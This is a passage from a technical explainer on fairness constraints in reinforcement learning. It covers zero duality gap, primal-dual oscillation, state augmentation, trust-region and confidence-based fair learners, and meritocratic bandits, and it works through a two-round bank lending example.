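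$$d(\lambda) = \begin{cases} 1.2 - 0.6\lambda & \text{if } \lambda \le 1/6, \\ 1.05 + 0.3\lambda & \text{if } 1/6 \le \lambda \le 1/2. \end{cases}$$

The minimum is 1.1, at $\lambda = 1/6$. That is exactly the profit of the best fair policy, so the duality gap is zero.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that this holds in general if the rewards are bounded and some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition). The result is not obvious, because returns are not concave in the policy and non-concave problems often have a duality gap.

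The proof uses occupancy measures. The average of the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different limits is also the occupancy measure of some policy. Returns are linear in the occupancy measure, so this policy earns the average of the two profits and has the average of the two gaps. The curve of best profit against the limit is therefore concave, and with Slater's condition this implies a zero duality gap. In the example, refusing all weak applicants gives a gap of 0.8 and a profit of 1.20, while lending to all weak applicants in B in round 1 gives a gap of −0.1 and a profit of 1.05. The line between these points has slope $0.15/0.9 = 1/6$ and passes through a gap of 0.2 and a profit of 1.10.

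The argument works only if policies can randomise. Without randomising, the bank can earn at most 1.05 within the limit, but the lowest bound is still 1.1, so the duality gap is 0.05.

Slater's condition also excludes exact parity. With $\epsilon = 0$, the two constraints are $J_A - J_B \le 0$ and $J_B - J_A \le 0$, and no policy can satisfy both strictly. In a finite problem, linear programming still guarantees a zero gap whenever a fair policy exists, but in larger problems the theorem requires a positive tolerance. If the benefit is the number of loans, any positive tolerance is enough, because some policy always makes the group returns equal.

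The theorem also assumes one fixed set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the decision-maker knows a transition probability only within a range and plans for the worst case. The duality gap is positive in this example but disappears when the range shrinks to a single value. So if a bank wants its fairness guarantee to hold for every plausible rate at which borrowers recover, there may be no price that leads to its best policy.

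For neural networks, Paternain and colleagues show that the loss can be made as small as desired if the network can come close enough to any policy. If the network's action probabilities are off by at most $\nu$ in total in every state, the normalised occupancy measure is off by at most $\nu/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 per state can grow to 1, half the largest possible distance, so a long horizon requires a very accurate network. The theorem also does not guarantee that training will find the right weights.

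### The price can be right while every policy is wrong

Finding the right price is not enough to give the bank the fair policy. The best policy refuses all weak applicants in B when the price is just below $1/6$, and lends to all of them in round 1 when it is just above. At exactly $1/6$, these policies and every mixture of them are equally good, so the bank has no reason to choose the lending probability of $2/3$ that the fair policy requires.

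The primal-dual loop therefore keeps jumping between the extremes. With a step size of 0.1 and a starting price of zero, it proceeds as follows:

| Iteration | Price | Weak applicants in B, round 1 | Gap | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | refuse | 0.8 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.06 | refuse | 0.8 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.12 | refuse | 0.8 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 0.18 | lend | −0.1 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 0.15 | refuse | 0.8 | 1.20 |
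| 6 | 0.21 | lend | −0.1 | 1.05 |
| 7 | 0.18 | lend | −0.1 | 1.05 |
| 8 | 0.15 | refuse | 0.8 | 1.20 |

From iteration 5 on, the loop repeats a cycle of one refusing policy and two lending policies. Over a full cycle, the average gap is $(0.8 - 0.1 - 0.1)/3 = 0.2$ and the average profit is 1.1, the same as for the best fair policy. But no single policy in the cycle is the best fair one, and a bank that stopped at iteration 8 would have a gap four times the limit. A smaller step size keeps the price closer to $1/6$ but doesn't change either kind of policy.

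The update rule explains why guarantees for these methods so often cover the average policy. Each update adds at least $\eta$ times the excess gap to the price, so after $K$ iterations from a price of zero,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(g(\pi_k) - \epsilon\big) \ \le\ \frac{\lambda_{K+1}}{\eta K}.$$

If the price stays bounded, the average excess shrinks towards zero. In the example, the price never exceeds 0.21, so after 100 iterations the average gap is at most 0.021 above the limit. The inequality does not bound the last policy's gap.

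A bank that knows the occupancy measures can average them and normalise to get a single policy. This is harder with neural networks because averaging the weights of two networks does not generally average their behaviour. The bank would instead have to store many networks and pick one at random. If it makes a single draw for everybody, it keeps only the expected gap within the limit.

### Keeping the price as part of the state

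Paternain and colleagues concluded that, under mild assumptions, primal-dual algorithms converge to the optimal solution. Two years later, the same four researchers showed in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) that the policies themselves need not converge. In their example, a robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, $R_1$ and $R_2$, and as much of the rest as possible at a base, $R_0$. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. Under the best policy, the robot chooses between its two options with equal probability at every step, so it spends a third of its time in each place.

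No fixed weights on the two regions make this the only optimal policy. If one region has a higher weight, the robot has no reason to visit the other. If the weights are equal and below 1, it does best by moving back and forth between the base and a region, spending half its time at the base. If they are equal and above 1, it does best by staying in a region for good. If both equal 1, all three places are worth the same and every policy is optimal.

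Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by continuing to adjust the price after training. They treat $\lambda$ as part of the state and use ordinary reinforcement learning to train one policy $\pi(a \mid s, \lambda)$ that works for a range of prices. In use, the system acts on the current price for a fixed number of steps, compares the reward it has collected with the requirement, and updates the price by the usual rule.

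The resulting sequence of states and actions provably meets every requirement in the long run with probability one. Its average reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the optimum, where $B$ bounds how far any single-step reward can be from its requirement. With $B = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the loss is at most 0.05 per step. The proof assumes Slater's condition and unbiased measurements of the policy's performance between updates.

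This works well for a robot, which can visit the regions in turn, but less well for a lender whose applicants change from one period to the next. If the two-round bank followed the cycle above with a new cohort of applicants each time, it would refuse every weak first-round applicant from B in one cohort out of three and lend to all of them in the other two. The long-run gap would be 0.2, but the gap in the refused cohorts would be 0.8. A fixed lending probability of $2/3$ has the same long-run gap and gives every cohort the same chance.

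The state can also include a running balance of how far the system is above or below its limit. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) compares two ways to use it. An earlier method by Sootla and colleagues aims to keep practically every run within the limit by giving a reward of minus infinity once the system exceeds it. The 2026 method instead uses a penalty that depends on the balance, and subtracts the change in that penalty from the reward. The subtracted amounts stay bounded and add up over a run to the final penalty minus the initial one, which makes it possible to bound both the lost reward and the violation.

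### Damping the oscillation

Another approach is to change the problem so that the best policy varies smoothly with the price. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) does this by rewarding the policy for randomness and penalising large multipliers. To see the effect on the two-round bank, suppose that the bonus for randomness applies only to first-round loans to weak applicants in B and has weight 0.1. The best lending probability is then

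$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(3\lambda - 0.5)/0.1}}.$$

It rises gradually, from 0.45 at a price of 0.16 to 0.67 at a price of 0.19. With a step size of 0.1, the loop now settles near $p = 2/3$.

The bonus distorts the problem a little, so the algorithm uses a smaller one when it has more episodes to learn from. Over $K$ episodes, the paper bounds both the regret (the reward lost compared with the best policy within the constraints) and the total violation by a quantity that grows as $K^{13/14}$, or about $K^{0.93}$. Slack in some episodes does not offset violations in others, so the cycle in the table would not satisfy the bound.

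The average violation therefore tends to zero, but the guarantee is weak in practice. The bound on the average falls as $K^{-1/14}$, so halving it takes $2^{14}$, or about 16,000, times as many episodes. If the bound on the total violation grew as $\sqrt{K}$, four times as many would be enough. The algorithm may do much better than its bound, but a lender could not rely on that.

A simpler measure is to update the price less often than the policy. *Beyond Scalar Welfare* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) does this for teams of agents that share resources, and calls the multiplier a "shadow price of unfairness". In one experiment, four agents share a server. With COMA, a standard multi-agent learning algorithm, the server is busy 98% of the time, but the largest share any agent gets is 0.83 and the smallest is practically zero. Adding the price lowers the largest share to 0.61 and raises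 the smallest to 0.03, with the server busy 95% of the time. In tests of upper limits on the price, allowing it above 12 to 15 brought little further benefit.

The unfairness measure they penalize has a flaw, however. It computes how far each agent's outcome lies above or below a band around the mean, then measures how unevenly these distances are spread. If two agents get 10 each and two get nothing, all four are 5 away from the mean. Their distances from the band are equal, so the measure is zero, and a primal-dual method won't correct the inequality because the constraint is already satisfied.

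### Trust-region updates for groups

With a neural network, the learner has to predict the gap under a new policy from data it collected under the old one, and the prediction gets less accurate the more the two policies differ. Trust-region methods therefore limit how much each update changes the policy. *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, by Satija and colleagues, builds on one such method, constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017.

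CPO uses the advantage $A^{\pi}(s,a)$, which is how much better it is to take action $a$ in state $s$ than to follow $\pi$ there. For a cost $C$ with limit $d$, the new policy $\pi$ maximises the expected advantage for reward subject to

$$J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_k,\, a \sim \pi}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] \le d, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_k}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k)\big] \le \delta.$$

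The left-hand condition limits the new policy's predicted cost, which is estimated from the states the old policy visits. The right-hand condition keeps the two policies close, where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. CPO is thus designed to stay within the limit at every update, while a basic primal-dual method may exceed it repeatedly.

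Satija and colleagues update the policy of one group $i$ at a time and hold the others fixed, so they need to predict only $J_i$. Each update must keep the predicted gap between group $i$ and every other group within $\epsilon$.

They also bound the error of the forecast. It is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\,\xi}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}},$$

where $\xi$ is the largest expected advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and a divergence of 0.01, this comes to about $1{,}400\,\xi$. Although $\xi$ is small when the policies are close, the bound is usually too loose to be useful, and the update that Satija and colleagues use in practice leaves the error term out. The method therefore keeps the gap within the limit only approximately.

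Updating one group at a time can also get stuck. Suppose the two-round bank starts with a policy that gives group A 1.0 loans per head and group B 0.8, for an average profit of 0.9. With A fixed, lending more to B would lose money. With B fixed, lending more to A would exceed the limit. Neither update changes the policy, even though the best fair policy earns 1.1. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that updates of this kind may miss the optimum. Setting a price and updating both groups together would avoid this, because at a price near $1/6$ refusing strong applicants in A loses more profit than it saves in penalties.

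### Experiments with simulated robots

Solving the trust-region problem exactly requires inverting a very large matrix, so Satija and colleagues tested two versions that need less computation. Both build on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm that also limits the size of each update. FOC-PPO computes the ideal new policy without regard to the network, then fits the network to it. Lagrangian-PPO subtracts the fairness term, weighted by multipliers, from PPO's objective. Both methods use one multiplier for each side of the fairness limit and adjust it after each batch of data.

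The first experiments used Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward by running. One group had the standard body, another had feet twice as large, and a third had ten times the friction. Satija and colleagues ran every method with ten random seeds. With the limit $\epsilon$ set to 10,000, the gap never reached it, and both fair methods performed nearly as well as ordinary PPO. With $\epsilon = 1{,}000$, ordinary PPO exceeded the limit, while both fair methods stayed within it throughout training but performed somewhat worse.

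In the navigation experiment, small and large agents had to reach a goal in a maze. The small agents could take a shorter route through a narrow opening, but the large ones, five times the size, had to take a longer route. Each step gave a penalty of 0.05 and reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, so the tolerance of $\epsilon = 0.5$ equaled the penalty for ten steps.

Small agents reached the goal sooner even when they moved at random, so the gap was above the limit from the start. The fair methods brought the gap down and kept it down, partly by holding the small agents back. The small agents' learning curve dipped, and they did not learn the task properly until the large agents could reach the goal consistently. This levelling down happened during training, in addition to any in the final policy.

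Satija and colleagues also tested trained policies in ten new copies of each environment, with $\epsilon = 500$ for Half-Cheetah and 0.5 for navigation. Neither fair method satisfied the limit perfectly, though both came much closer than ordinary PPO. FOC-PPO earned only slightly more reward than the simpler Lagrangian-PPO, which may therefore be good enough. The experiments gave every group the same amount of data for each update, which a lender with few applicants from one group could not do.

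### Parity on several tasks

A policy that is fair on one measure of benefit can be unfair on another. For example, a bank might equalise the number of loans per head but offer one group much smaller loans. This is why *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* limits the gap on each task separately. With $Z$ groups and $M$ tasks, each group's update involves $2M(Z-1)$ one-sided constraints, each with its own multiplier, so five groups and three tasks require 24 multipliers per group.

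A small experiment shows why the separate constraints matter. Agents from two groups swim along a river with seven positions. One task rewards them for reaching the far end, and the other for passing the third position. Although the tasks are closely related, an algorithm that constrained only the first produced large gaps between the groups on the second. The multi-task algorithm had no significant violations on either.

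The larger experiments used pairs of simulated robots as the groups, and running forwards and running backwards as the two tasks. The comparison method was Satija and colleagues' algorithm, modified to switch its single constraint between the tasks during training. The table gives the larger of the two tasks' fairness violations, with standard errors.

| Groups | One task constrained at a time | Both tasks constrained |
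|---|---|---|
| Ant and Humanoid | 406 ± 16 | 336 ± 13 |
| Hopper and Humanoid | 469 ± 33 | 238 ± 30 |
| Hopper and high-gravity Half-Cheetah | 856 ± 114 | 589 ± 81 |
| Standard and high-gravity Half-Cheetah | 310 ± 72 | 219 ± 48 |
| Standard and big-footed Half-Cheetah | 392 ± 44 | 166 ± 30 |
| Hopper and high-friction Half-Cheetah | 805 ± 105 | 488 ± 78 |

Constraining both tasks reduced the violation by 17% to 58%, but it remained well above zero for every pair. Four of the pairs combine robots with quite different bodies, although the paper's theory assumes that all groups have the same states and actions. The two pairs of Half-Cheetahs are closer to the case of people who differ in their circumstances.

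### A lending test and an alternative without prices

*Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk et al., 2024) tested Lagrangian-PPO on a simulated lender with 10,000 loan decisions per run. It measured recall, the share of applicants who would repay that actually get a loan. Under ordinary PPO, recall was 0.95 in the advantaged group and 0.42 in the disadvantaged group. Lagrangian-PPO raised the disadvantaged group's recall to 0.72, while the bank's return fell from 3,869 to 3,440. Results varied widely between runs, and the remaining recall gap was 0.25 ± 0.16 (95% confidence interval). Part of that gap may remain because Lagrangian-PPO limits the difference in the groups' returns, not in their recall.

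Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues propose to avoid constrained optimisation altogether. Their method uses a bisimulation metric, which treats two states as close if they bring similar rewards and lead to similar later states. For a state $s_i$ in group $i$ and a state $s_j$ in group $j$, the metric satisfies

$$d(s_i, s_j) = |R^\pi(s_i) - R^\pi(s_j)| + \gamma\, W_d(s_i, s_j),$$

where $W_d$ is the distance between the distributions of next states, itself measured with $d$. The difference in expected return from the two states is never larger than $d$. The method therefore adds a learned, group-specific correction to the reward so as to reduce $d$ between comparable members of different groups, and then runs an ordinary algorithm such as PPO. In one version it also alters the credit scores that the lender sees.

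In the lending test, this gave a recall of 1.00 in both groups and a return of 3,583. High recall alone is weak evidence of good lending, because a bank that lends to everyone also has a recall of 1. ELBERT-PO got similar results in the same test while keeping constraints, with a recall gap of 0.02 and a return of 3,636.

The theoretical guarantee is also limited because the metric bounds only the difference in the corrected reward, and the correction can depend on the group. In principle, a bonus for group B could equalise the corrected rewards without its members receiving any more loans. The method also has no tolerance $\epsilon$ for a regulator to set, so someone still has to measure the gap in actual benefits and decide whether it is small enough.

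## Staying within the fairness limit while the environment is still unknown

An unfair policy harms nobody in simulation, and the designer can discard it. A bank that learns from real loans, however, tests every policy on real applicants. It cannot predict the gap a policy will produce until it knows how loans affect people, and it can only learn that by lending.

Suppose the two-round bank, with its limit of 0.2 on the gap in loans per head, does not know how often weak applicants become strong after a loan. The true rate is 0.5, but after some experience the bank can say only that the rate lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Its policy depends on the rate it plans for:

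| Rate the bank plans for | Chance of a loan for weak applicants in B, round 1 | Actual gap | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 1.08 |
| 0.50 (true) | 0.67 | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 1.11 |

A bank that plans for the high rate makes too few loans to close the gap, so it exceeds the fairness limit. Exceeding the limit lets it earn more than the best fair policy. Planning for the low rate keeps the bank within the limit for any true rate in the range, but here this caution costs it 0.02 per applicant.

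### Three levels of guarantee

The weakest guarantee covers only the final policy, which is enough for a learner that trains in a simulator.

A stronger guarantee limits the total violation over $K$ episodes, where an episode is one complete run of the decision process, such as one applicant's two rounds. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, analyse a learner that resembles the optimistic bank in the table. Before each episode, the learner computes a range of plausible values for every transition probability, reward and cost, then picks the policy that would be best if the most favourable values were true. It may exceed the limit while the ranges are wide, but each episode adds data on the decisions it made. After $n$ observations of a decision, the width of the range is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

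The errors add up to a total violation that grows as $\sqrt{K}$, apart from logarithmic factors. With 100 times as many applicants, the bound on the total violation is about ten times as large, and the bound on the average violation is about a tenth as large. The learner does not need to know a fair policy at the start, as long as one exists.

How one adds up the violations matters. For this method, Efroni and colleagues bound the sum of the violations alone:

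$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\{0,\ g(\pi_k) - \epsilon\}.$$

Their primal-dual methods need less computation, but for these they could bound only the signed sum of $g(\pi_k) - \epsilon$, in which slack in one episode cancels a violation in another. The primal-dual bank that cycles between refusing and lending exceeds the limit in one episode out of three, yet its signed sum over each cycle is zero. The bound in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* does not allow this cancellation, but it grows much faster than $\sqrt K$.

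The strongest guarantee is that, with high probability, no policy the learner ever uses exceeds the limit. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) achieves this for an ordinary safety constraint, provided the learner starts with a policy known to be strictly within the limit.

They also consider a learner that knows such a policy exists, and how far within the limit it is, but not which policy it is. This learner adds a safety margin to the constraint and shrinks the margin over time. Its total violation stays below a constant however long it runs. But the total is a signed sum, so later caution helps cancel early violations in the total without undoing them for the people affected.

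### Exploring first and committing afterwards

The simplest way to stay fair while learning is to use a policy whose fairness does not depend on the unknown dynamics. Wen and colleagues use one that gives the same expected benefit per round in every state. If the benefit is a loan, this policy gives every applicant the same chance of approval, whatever their record.

The bank follows this conservative policy for $N_0$ episodes and counts the transitions. It estimates $P(s' \mid s,a)$ as the fraction of times that action $a$ in state $s$ led to $s'$. It then computes the best policy for the estimated dynamics with a tolerance of $\epsilon/2$, and uses that policy for all remaining episodes. The other half of the tolerance leaves room for errors in the estimates.

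Wen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the final policy has a true gap of at most $\epsilon$ if

$$N_0 = \frac{128\, T^2 |S|^2 R_{\max}^2 \log(2|S|^2|A|/\delta)}{\lambda_0^2\, \epsilon^2}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of rounds, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward or benefit in a round, and $\lambda_0$ is a lower limit on how often the exploring policy visits each state-action pair. Since $\lambda_0$ must be positive, the bank has to try every action in every state. It could do this by using a lottery to lend to half of all applicants, but not by lending to everyone, because then it would never observe the effect of a refusal.

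For the two-round bank with $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives more than ten billion applicants. Worst-case bounds like this are usually very loose, and far fewer applicants would probably be enough in practice, but the proof would no longer apply.

The final policy also earns within $\epsilon$ of the best policy whose gap is at most $\epsilon/4$. Exploration therefore costs an amount proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, and the remaining episodes cost at most $\epsilon$ each. Over $N$ episodes, the sum of the two is smallest when $\epsilon$ is proportional to $N^{-1/3}$, which gives a regret of order $N^{2/3}$. (Wen and colleagues print $N^{-2/3}$, but $N_0$ would then be larger than $N$.)

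This regret bound is less favourable than it looks. The same $\epsilon$ is also the fairness tolerance, so the bound applies to a fairness limit that tightens as the number of applicants grows. The bound also compares the bank with a policy whose limit is four times as strict as the bank's.

Wen and colleagues separately consider a bank that knows the dynamics but not the current condition of its population, and that cannot start again with new applicants. The bank follows the conservative policy until the population settles into a stable distribution, which the bank can calculate from the dynamics, and then plans from that distribution. The resulting policy is close to optimal from that point on, but the population may by then be in a worse condition than it would have been under a better policy.

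### Certifying each policy before using it

A bank that explores and then commits makes no use of anything it learns after committing. The algorithm that Satija and colleagues propose for small, finite problems keeps learning throughout. It starts from a policy $\pi_0$ with a known gap of at most $\epsilon_0$, strictly below the limit $\epsilon$. The difference $\epsilon - \epsilon_0$ is the slack. Before each episode, the bank does the following:

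1. It estimates the transition probabilities, the benefits $\rho$ and its own rewards $R$ from all earlier episodes.
2. It computes a confidence width for each state-action pair from $n(s,a)$, the number of times it has observed that pair at the same step:

$$\beta(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{\log\big(4|Z|^2|\tilde S|^2|A|HK/\delta\big)}{\max\{1,\, n(s,a)\}}}.$$

3. It forms a high and a low estimate of the benefit, $\hat\rho \pm (1 + |Z||\tilde S|H)\,\beta$.
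4. It computes the largest gap that $\pi_0$ could have according to these estimates. If that is more than $(\epsilon+\epsilon_0)/2$, it uses $\pi_0$ for this episode.
5. Otherwise, it solves a linear program for the most profitable policy that passes the worst-case test for every ordered pair of groups:

$$\overline{J}_i(\pi) - \underline{J}_j(\pi) \le \epsilon.$$

In these formulas, $|Z|$ is the number of groups, $|\tilde S|$ the number of states within a group, and $H$ the number of steps in an episode. The return $\overline J_i$ uses the high estimate of the benefit for group $i$, and $\underline J_j$ uses the low estimate for group $j$.

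In the step 3 multiplier, the 1 covers error in the benefit itself. The term $|Z||\tilde S|H$ covers error in the transitions, because the probability of each possible next state may be wrong by $\beta$, and being in a different state can change the remaining benefit by at most $H$.

The bank solves the fair linear program with estimated dynamics and adjusted rewards. It uses a high estimate of its own profit, which encourages it to try decisions it knows little about, but is cautious when estimating fairness. As data accumulate, the confidence intervals narrow and more policies pass the fairness test.

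### Why parity needs a high and a low estimate

An ordinary safety constraint limits one total, such as the expected number of accidents. Liu and colleagues therefore need only overestimate the cost. A policy that meets the limit with every cost overstated also meets it in reality.

The same adjustment fails when the constraint compares two groups. Suppose a policy gives group A an estimated 1.6 loans per head and group B 1.5, and each estimate may be off by 0.1. The estimated gap is 0.1, and it stays the same if the bank raises or lowers both estimates by 0.1. But the true figures could be 1.7 and 1.4, a gap of 0.3, which exceeds the limit of 0.2. To find this worst case, the bank has to use the high estimate for A and the low estimate for B.

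It also has to make the opposite comparison, in case group B is ahead, so each group needs both estimates. With five groups, there are 20 ordered pairs to check.

This shows that pessimism about each group's benefit is not enough for group fairness. Satija and colleagues make the broader claim that pessimism is not enough, but the bank can also be pessimistic about the gap by treating it as a single cost, as in the CMDP form of return parity. A high estimate of that cost overstates A's loans and understates B's, which is the same test. The change from the method of Liu and colleagues is therefore smaller than it first appears, although the proof still has to deal with every pair of groups.

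### The two theorems and the role of slack

Satija and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap between every pair of groups is at most $\epsilon$ under every policy the bank uses. With that probability, all the true values lie within the confidence ranges, so the true return of group $i$ is at most $\overline J_i$ and that of group $j$ is at least $\underline J_j$. The true gap therefore cannot exceed the worst-case gap. The starting policy is fair by assumption.

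The theorem concerns expected returns. Each episode contains one applicant from one group, so no single episode can show a gap between groups. The loans the bank actually makes to each group in a month may differ by more than the limit through chance alone.

The second theorem bounds the regret over $K$ episodes. Apart from logarithmic factors, it is at most of order

$$\frac{H^3}{\epsilon-\epsilon_0}\sqrt{|Z|^3|\tilde S|^3|A|K} \;+\; \frac{H^5|Z|^5|\tilde S|^3|A|}{\min\{\epsilon-\epsilon_0,\ (\epsilon-\epsilon_0)^2\}}.$$

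The first term grows as $\sqrt K$, compared with $N^{2/3}$ for exploring and then committing. Ignoring constants, that is 1,000 instead of 10,000 for a million applicants. Regret is also measured against the best policy under the full tolerance $\epsilon$. The second term comes from the episodes in which the bank has to use $\pi_0$, and it does not grow with $K$.

Halving the slack doubles the first term and, if the slack is below 1, quadruples the second. The reason is that the best fair policy often uses the whole tolerance, so it fails the worst-case test while the estimates are rough. The bank can still certify a mixture of that policy and $\pi_0$. If uncertainty adds $\Delta$ to the apparent gap of the best policy, its share in the mixture can be at least

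$$\frac{\epsilon-\epsilon_0}{\epsilon-\epsilon_0+2\Delta}.$$

With $\Delta = 0.3$, this share is 25% if the slack is 0.2 but only about 3% if the slack is 0.02. A bank whose starting policy barely meets the fairness limit therefore has little room to try other policies.

### The credit-lending test

Satija and colleagues tested the algorithm on their lending example, in which a refusal can lower credit scores only in the disadvantaged group. The simulated bank made five decisions per applicant. When the bank knew the dynamics, a limit of 0.11 reduced the gap in approved loans from 50 to 10, while the bank's return fell only from 13.64 to 13.58.

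The comparison learner started with the same policy but then treated its estimates as exact and used them to solve the fair linear program. It had very low regret but many fairness violations. This is expected because the program often picks a policy right at the limit, where any underestimate of the gap leads to a violation. The cautious algorithm had close to zero violations, and its regret grew more slowly than the number of episodes. These results held whether the disadvantaged group made up 10%, 50% or 90% of applicants.

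However, Satija and colleagues tested the algorithm with confidence widths multiplied by 0.0005, and the zero-violation theorem does not cover widths that small. With the full widths, the learner would need millions of episodes before it left the starting policy. A width shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so this scaling is equivalent to counting every observation four million times.

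In a second test, a river-swimming task with 20,000 episodes and similarly reduced widths, the cautious learner used an unfair policy three times, all when it first left the starting policy. The learner that trusted its estimates used one about 2,500 times. The reduced widths worked well in both simulations, but a lender would have no proof that they would work for its own applicants.

Suppose the two-round bank expects 20 million applicants, sets $\delta = 0.05$ and starts by lending to everyone. With the full widths that the proof requires, it would have to keep lending to everyone for about the first 12 million applicants.

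### Learning under a limit in every round

Deng and colleagues require equal acceptance rates at each step, either overall or among qualified people. Their learner does not need a fair starting policy. It estimates the dynamics by counting and adds a bonus to the rewards of decisions it has rarely tried. Deng and colleagues allow for uncertainty by loosening the fairness test, whereas Satija and colleagues tighten it. They set the tolerance wide enough for the best fair policy to pass under the estimated dynamics, then narrow it as data accumulate.

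To keep collecting data, the learner must accept every type of applicant with at least a minimum probability. Deng and colleagues suggest a minimum of $k^{-1/3}$ in episode $k$, which is 10% in episode 1,000 and 1% in episode 1,000,000.

After an initial period, both the loss of reward and the average violation per step shrink at least as fast as $k^{-1/3}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the bound takes about eight times as many episodes, and the total violation may grow as $K^{2/3}$, faster than the $\sqrt K$ of Efroni and colleagues. But the measure is stricter because it adds up the absolute gaps at each step, so a bank cannot offset a bad round with a good one.

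The proof needs strong assumptions. After either decision, every state must have at least some fixed probability of leading to every other state in one step. For example, a person with the lowest credit score must have some chance of having the highest score one step later. The two-round bank fails this condition because its strong applicants never become weak. The best fair policy must also sometimes refuse the best applicants and sometimes accept the worst.

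Deng and colleagues tested the method on simulated applicants with five levels of credit score, based on American score data for Black and non-Hispanic White people. Each episode had eight steps, and the learner updated its policy at intervals that doubled, up to episode 262,144. At the same reward, the method had smaller violations than a learner with a fixed penalty for unfairness. The violations leveled off during training.

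### Where a fair starting policy would come from

Satija and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a fair starting policy with known slack is a strong assumption. They argue that zero violation is impossible without a similar assumption, since a learner that knows nothing about its environment may be unfair in the first episode. For lending, they suggest a starting policy that grants every application, so that $\epsilon_0 = 0$ and the bank has the whole tolerance as slack.

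For the two-round bank, that policy earns 0.3 less per applicant than the best fair policy. Over 12 million applicants, the difference is 3.6 million times the profit on a good loan. If a loan to a weak applicant loses 3 instead of 1, the best fair policy earns 0.9 per applicant, while lending to everyone loses 0.4, which few banks could sustain for long.

Exploring this way can also reduce earnings only slightly. In a simulation by Wen and colleagues, the best policy that ignored applicants' records earned 10.00, compared with 10.40 for their fair policy with a tolerance of 0.1. But they had set the interest rate so that the bank would profit from the average applicant. How much exploring this way reduces earnings depends mainly on whether the average applicant is profitable.

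Lending to everyone harms applicants too. When the two-round bank does this, group B takes on 0.9 loss-making loans per person and group A takes on 0.3, and the constraint counts all of these loans as benefits. Refusing everyone also gives a gap of zero and meets the formal assumption, so the assumption guarantees little about how people are treated.

Satija and colleagues also suggest starting from any existing policy that the practitioner regards as fair and setting the limit so that the policy meets it. The two-round bank's existing policy would probably be the most profitable one, which has a gap of 0.8. It would meet only a limit above 0.8, so current practice would determine the limit. Satija and colleagues also propose extracting a starting policy from past records, but those records would have to come from a fair policy.

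The problem is harder when the benefit depends on what happens to people after the decision. Suppose the benefit is being strong in round 2, and the limit on the gap is again 0.2. Lending to every weak applicant in group B and to none in group A gives a gap of 0.1 if half of those who get a loan become strong. If only a quarter do, the gap is 0.25, which is over the limit. The bank is still trying to learn the recovery rate, so it can't tell whether this policy is a fair place to start.

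## Meritocratic fairness as a limit on exploration

Under meritocratic fairness, a learner always has a fair policy to start from, which it may lack under a group fairness constraint. It can choose among the available actions with equal probability, which never favours a worse action over a better one. However, it may have to keep choosing at random for a long time before it knows enough to do anything else.

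### Choosing among classes of applicant

Joseph and colleagues introduced the rule for multi-armed bandit problems, which have a single state, so today's decision has no effect on tomorrow's applicants. Each option is called an arm. Suppose a loan officer has sorted applicants into $k$ classes and makes one loan per round. A loan to class $i$ has an unknown average payoff $\mu_i$ between 0 and 1. The rule requires that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the officer never gives one class a higher chance of the loan than another unless its average payoff is higher.

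Two classes with equal averages must therefore have equal chances. An officer who cannot yet rule out a tie has to treat the two classes alike, even if one looks better so far.

Joseph and colleagues' algorithm, FairBandits, does this with confidence intervals. If the officer has made $n_i$ loans to class $i$ by round $t$, the interval is the average payoff so far plus or minus

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(3.29\,(t+1)^2/\delta\big)}{2 n_i}}.$$

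Classes whose intervals overlap get the same chance, and overlaps can form a chain. Suppose the intervals are 0.70 to 0.80 for class 1, 0.62 to 0.72 for class 2 and 0.55 to 0.65 for class 3. The officer already knows that class 1 is better than class 3. But class 2 might equal either of them, so it must have the same chance as each, which gives all three a chance of one third. After further loans narrow the interval for class 2 to between 0.66 and 0.69, it no longer overlaps the other two, and FairBandits permanently drops classes 2 and 3.

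FairBandits is fair whenever every interval always contains its class's true average, which happens with probability at least $1-\delta$. In that case, each class that FairBandits drops is worse than every class it keeps, and the classes it keeps are all equally likely to be chosen.

Waiting for the intervals to separate can take a lot of data. If two classes have true averages of 0.80 and 0.75 and $\delta = 0.05$, the officer must make about 20,000 loans to each class before favouring the better one.

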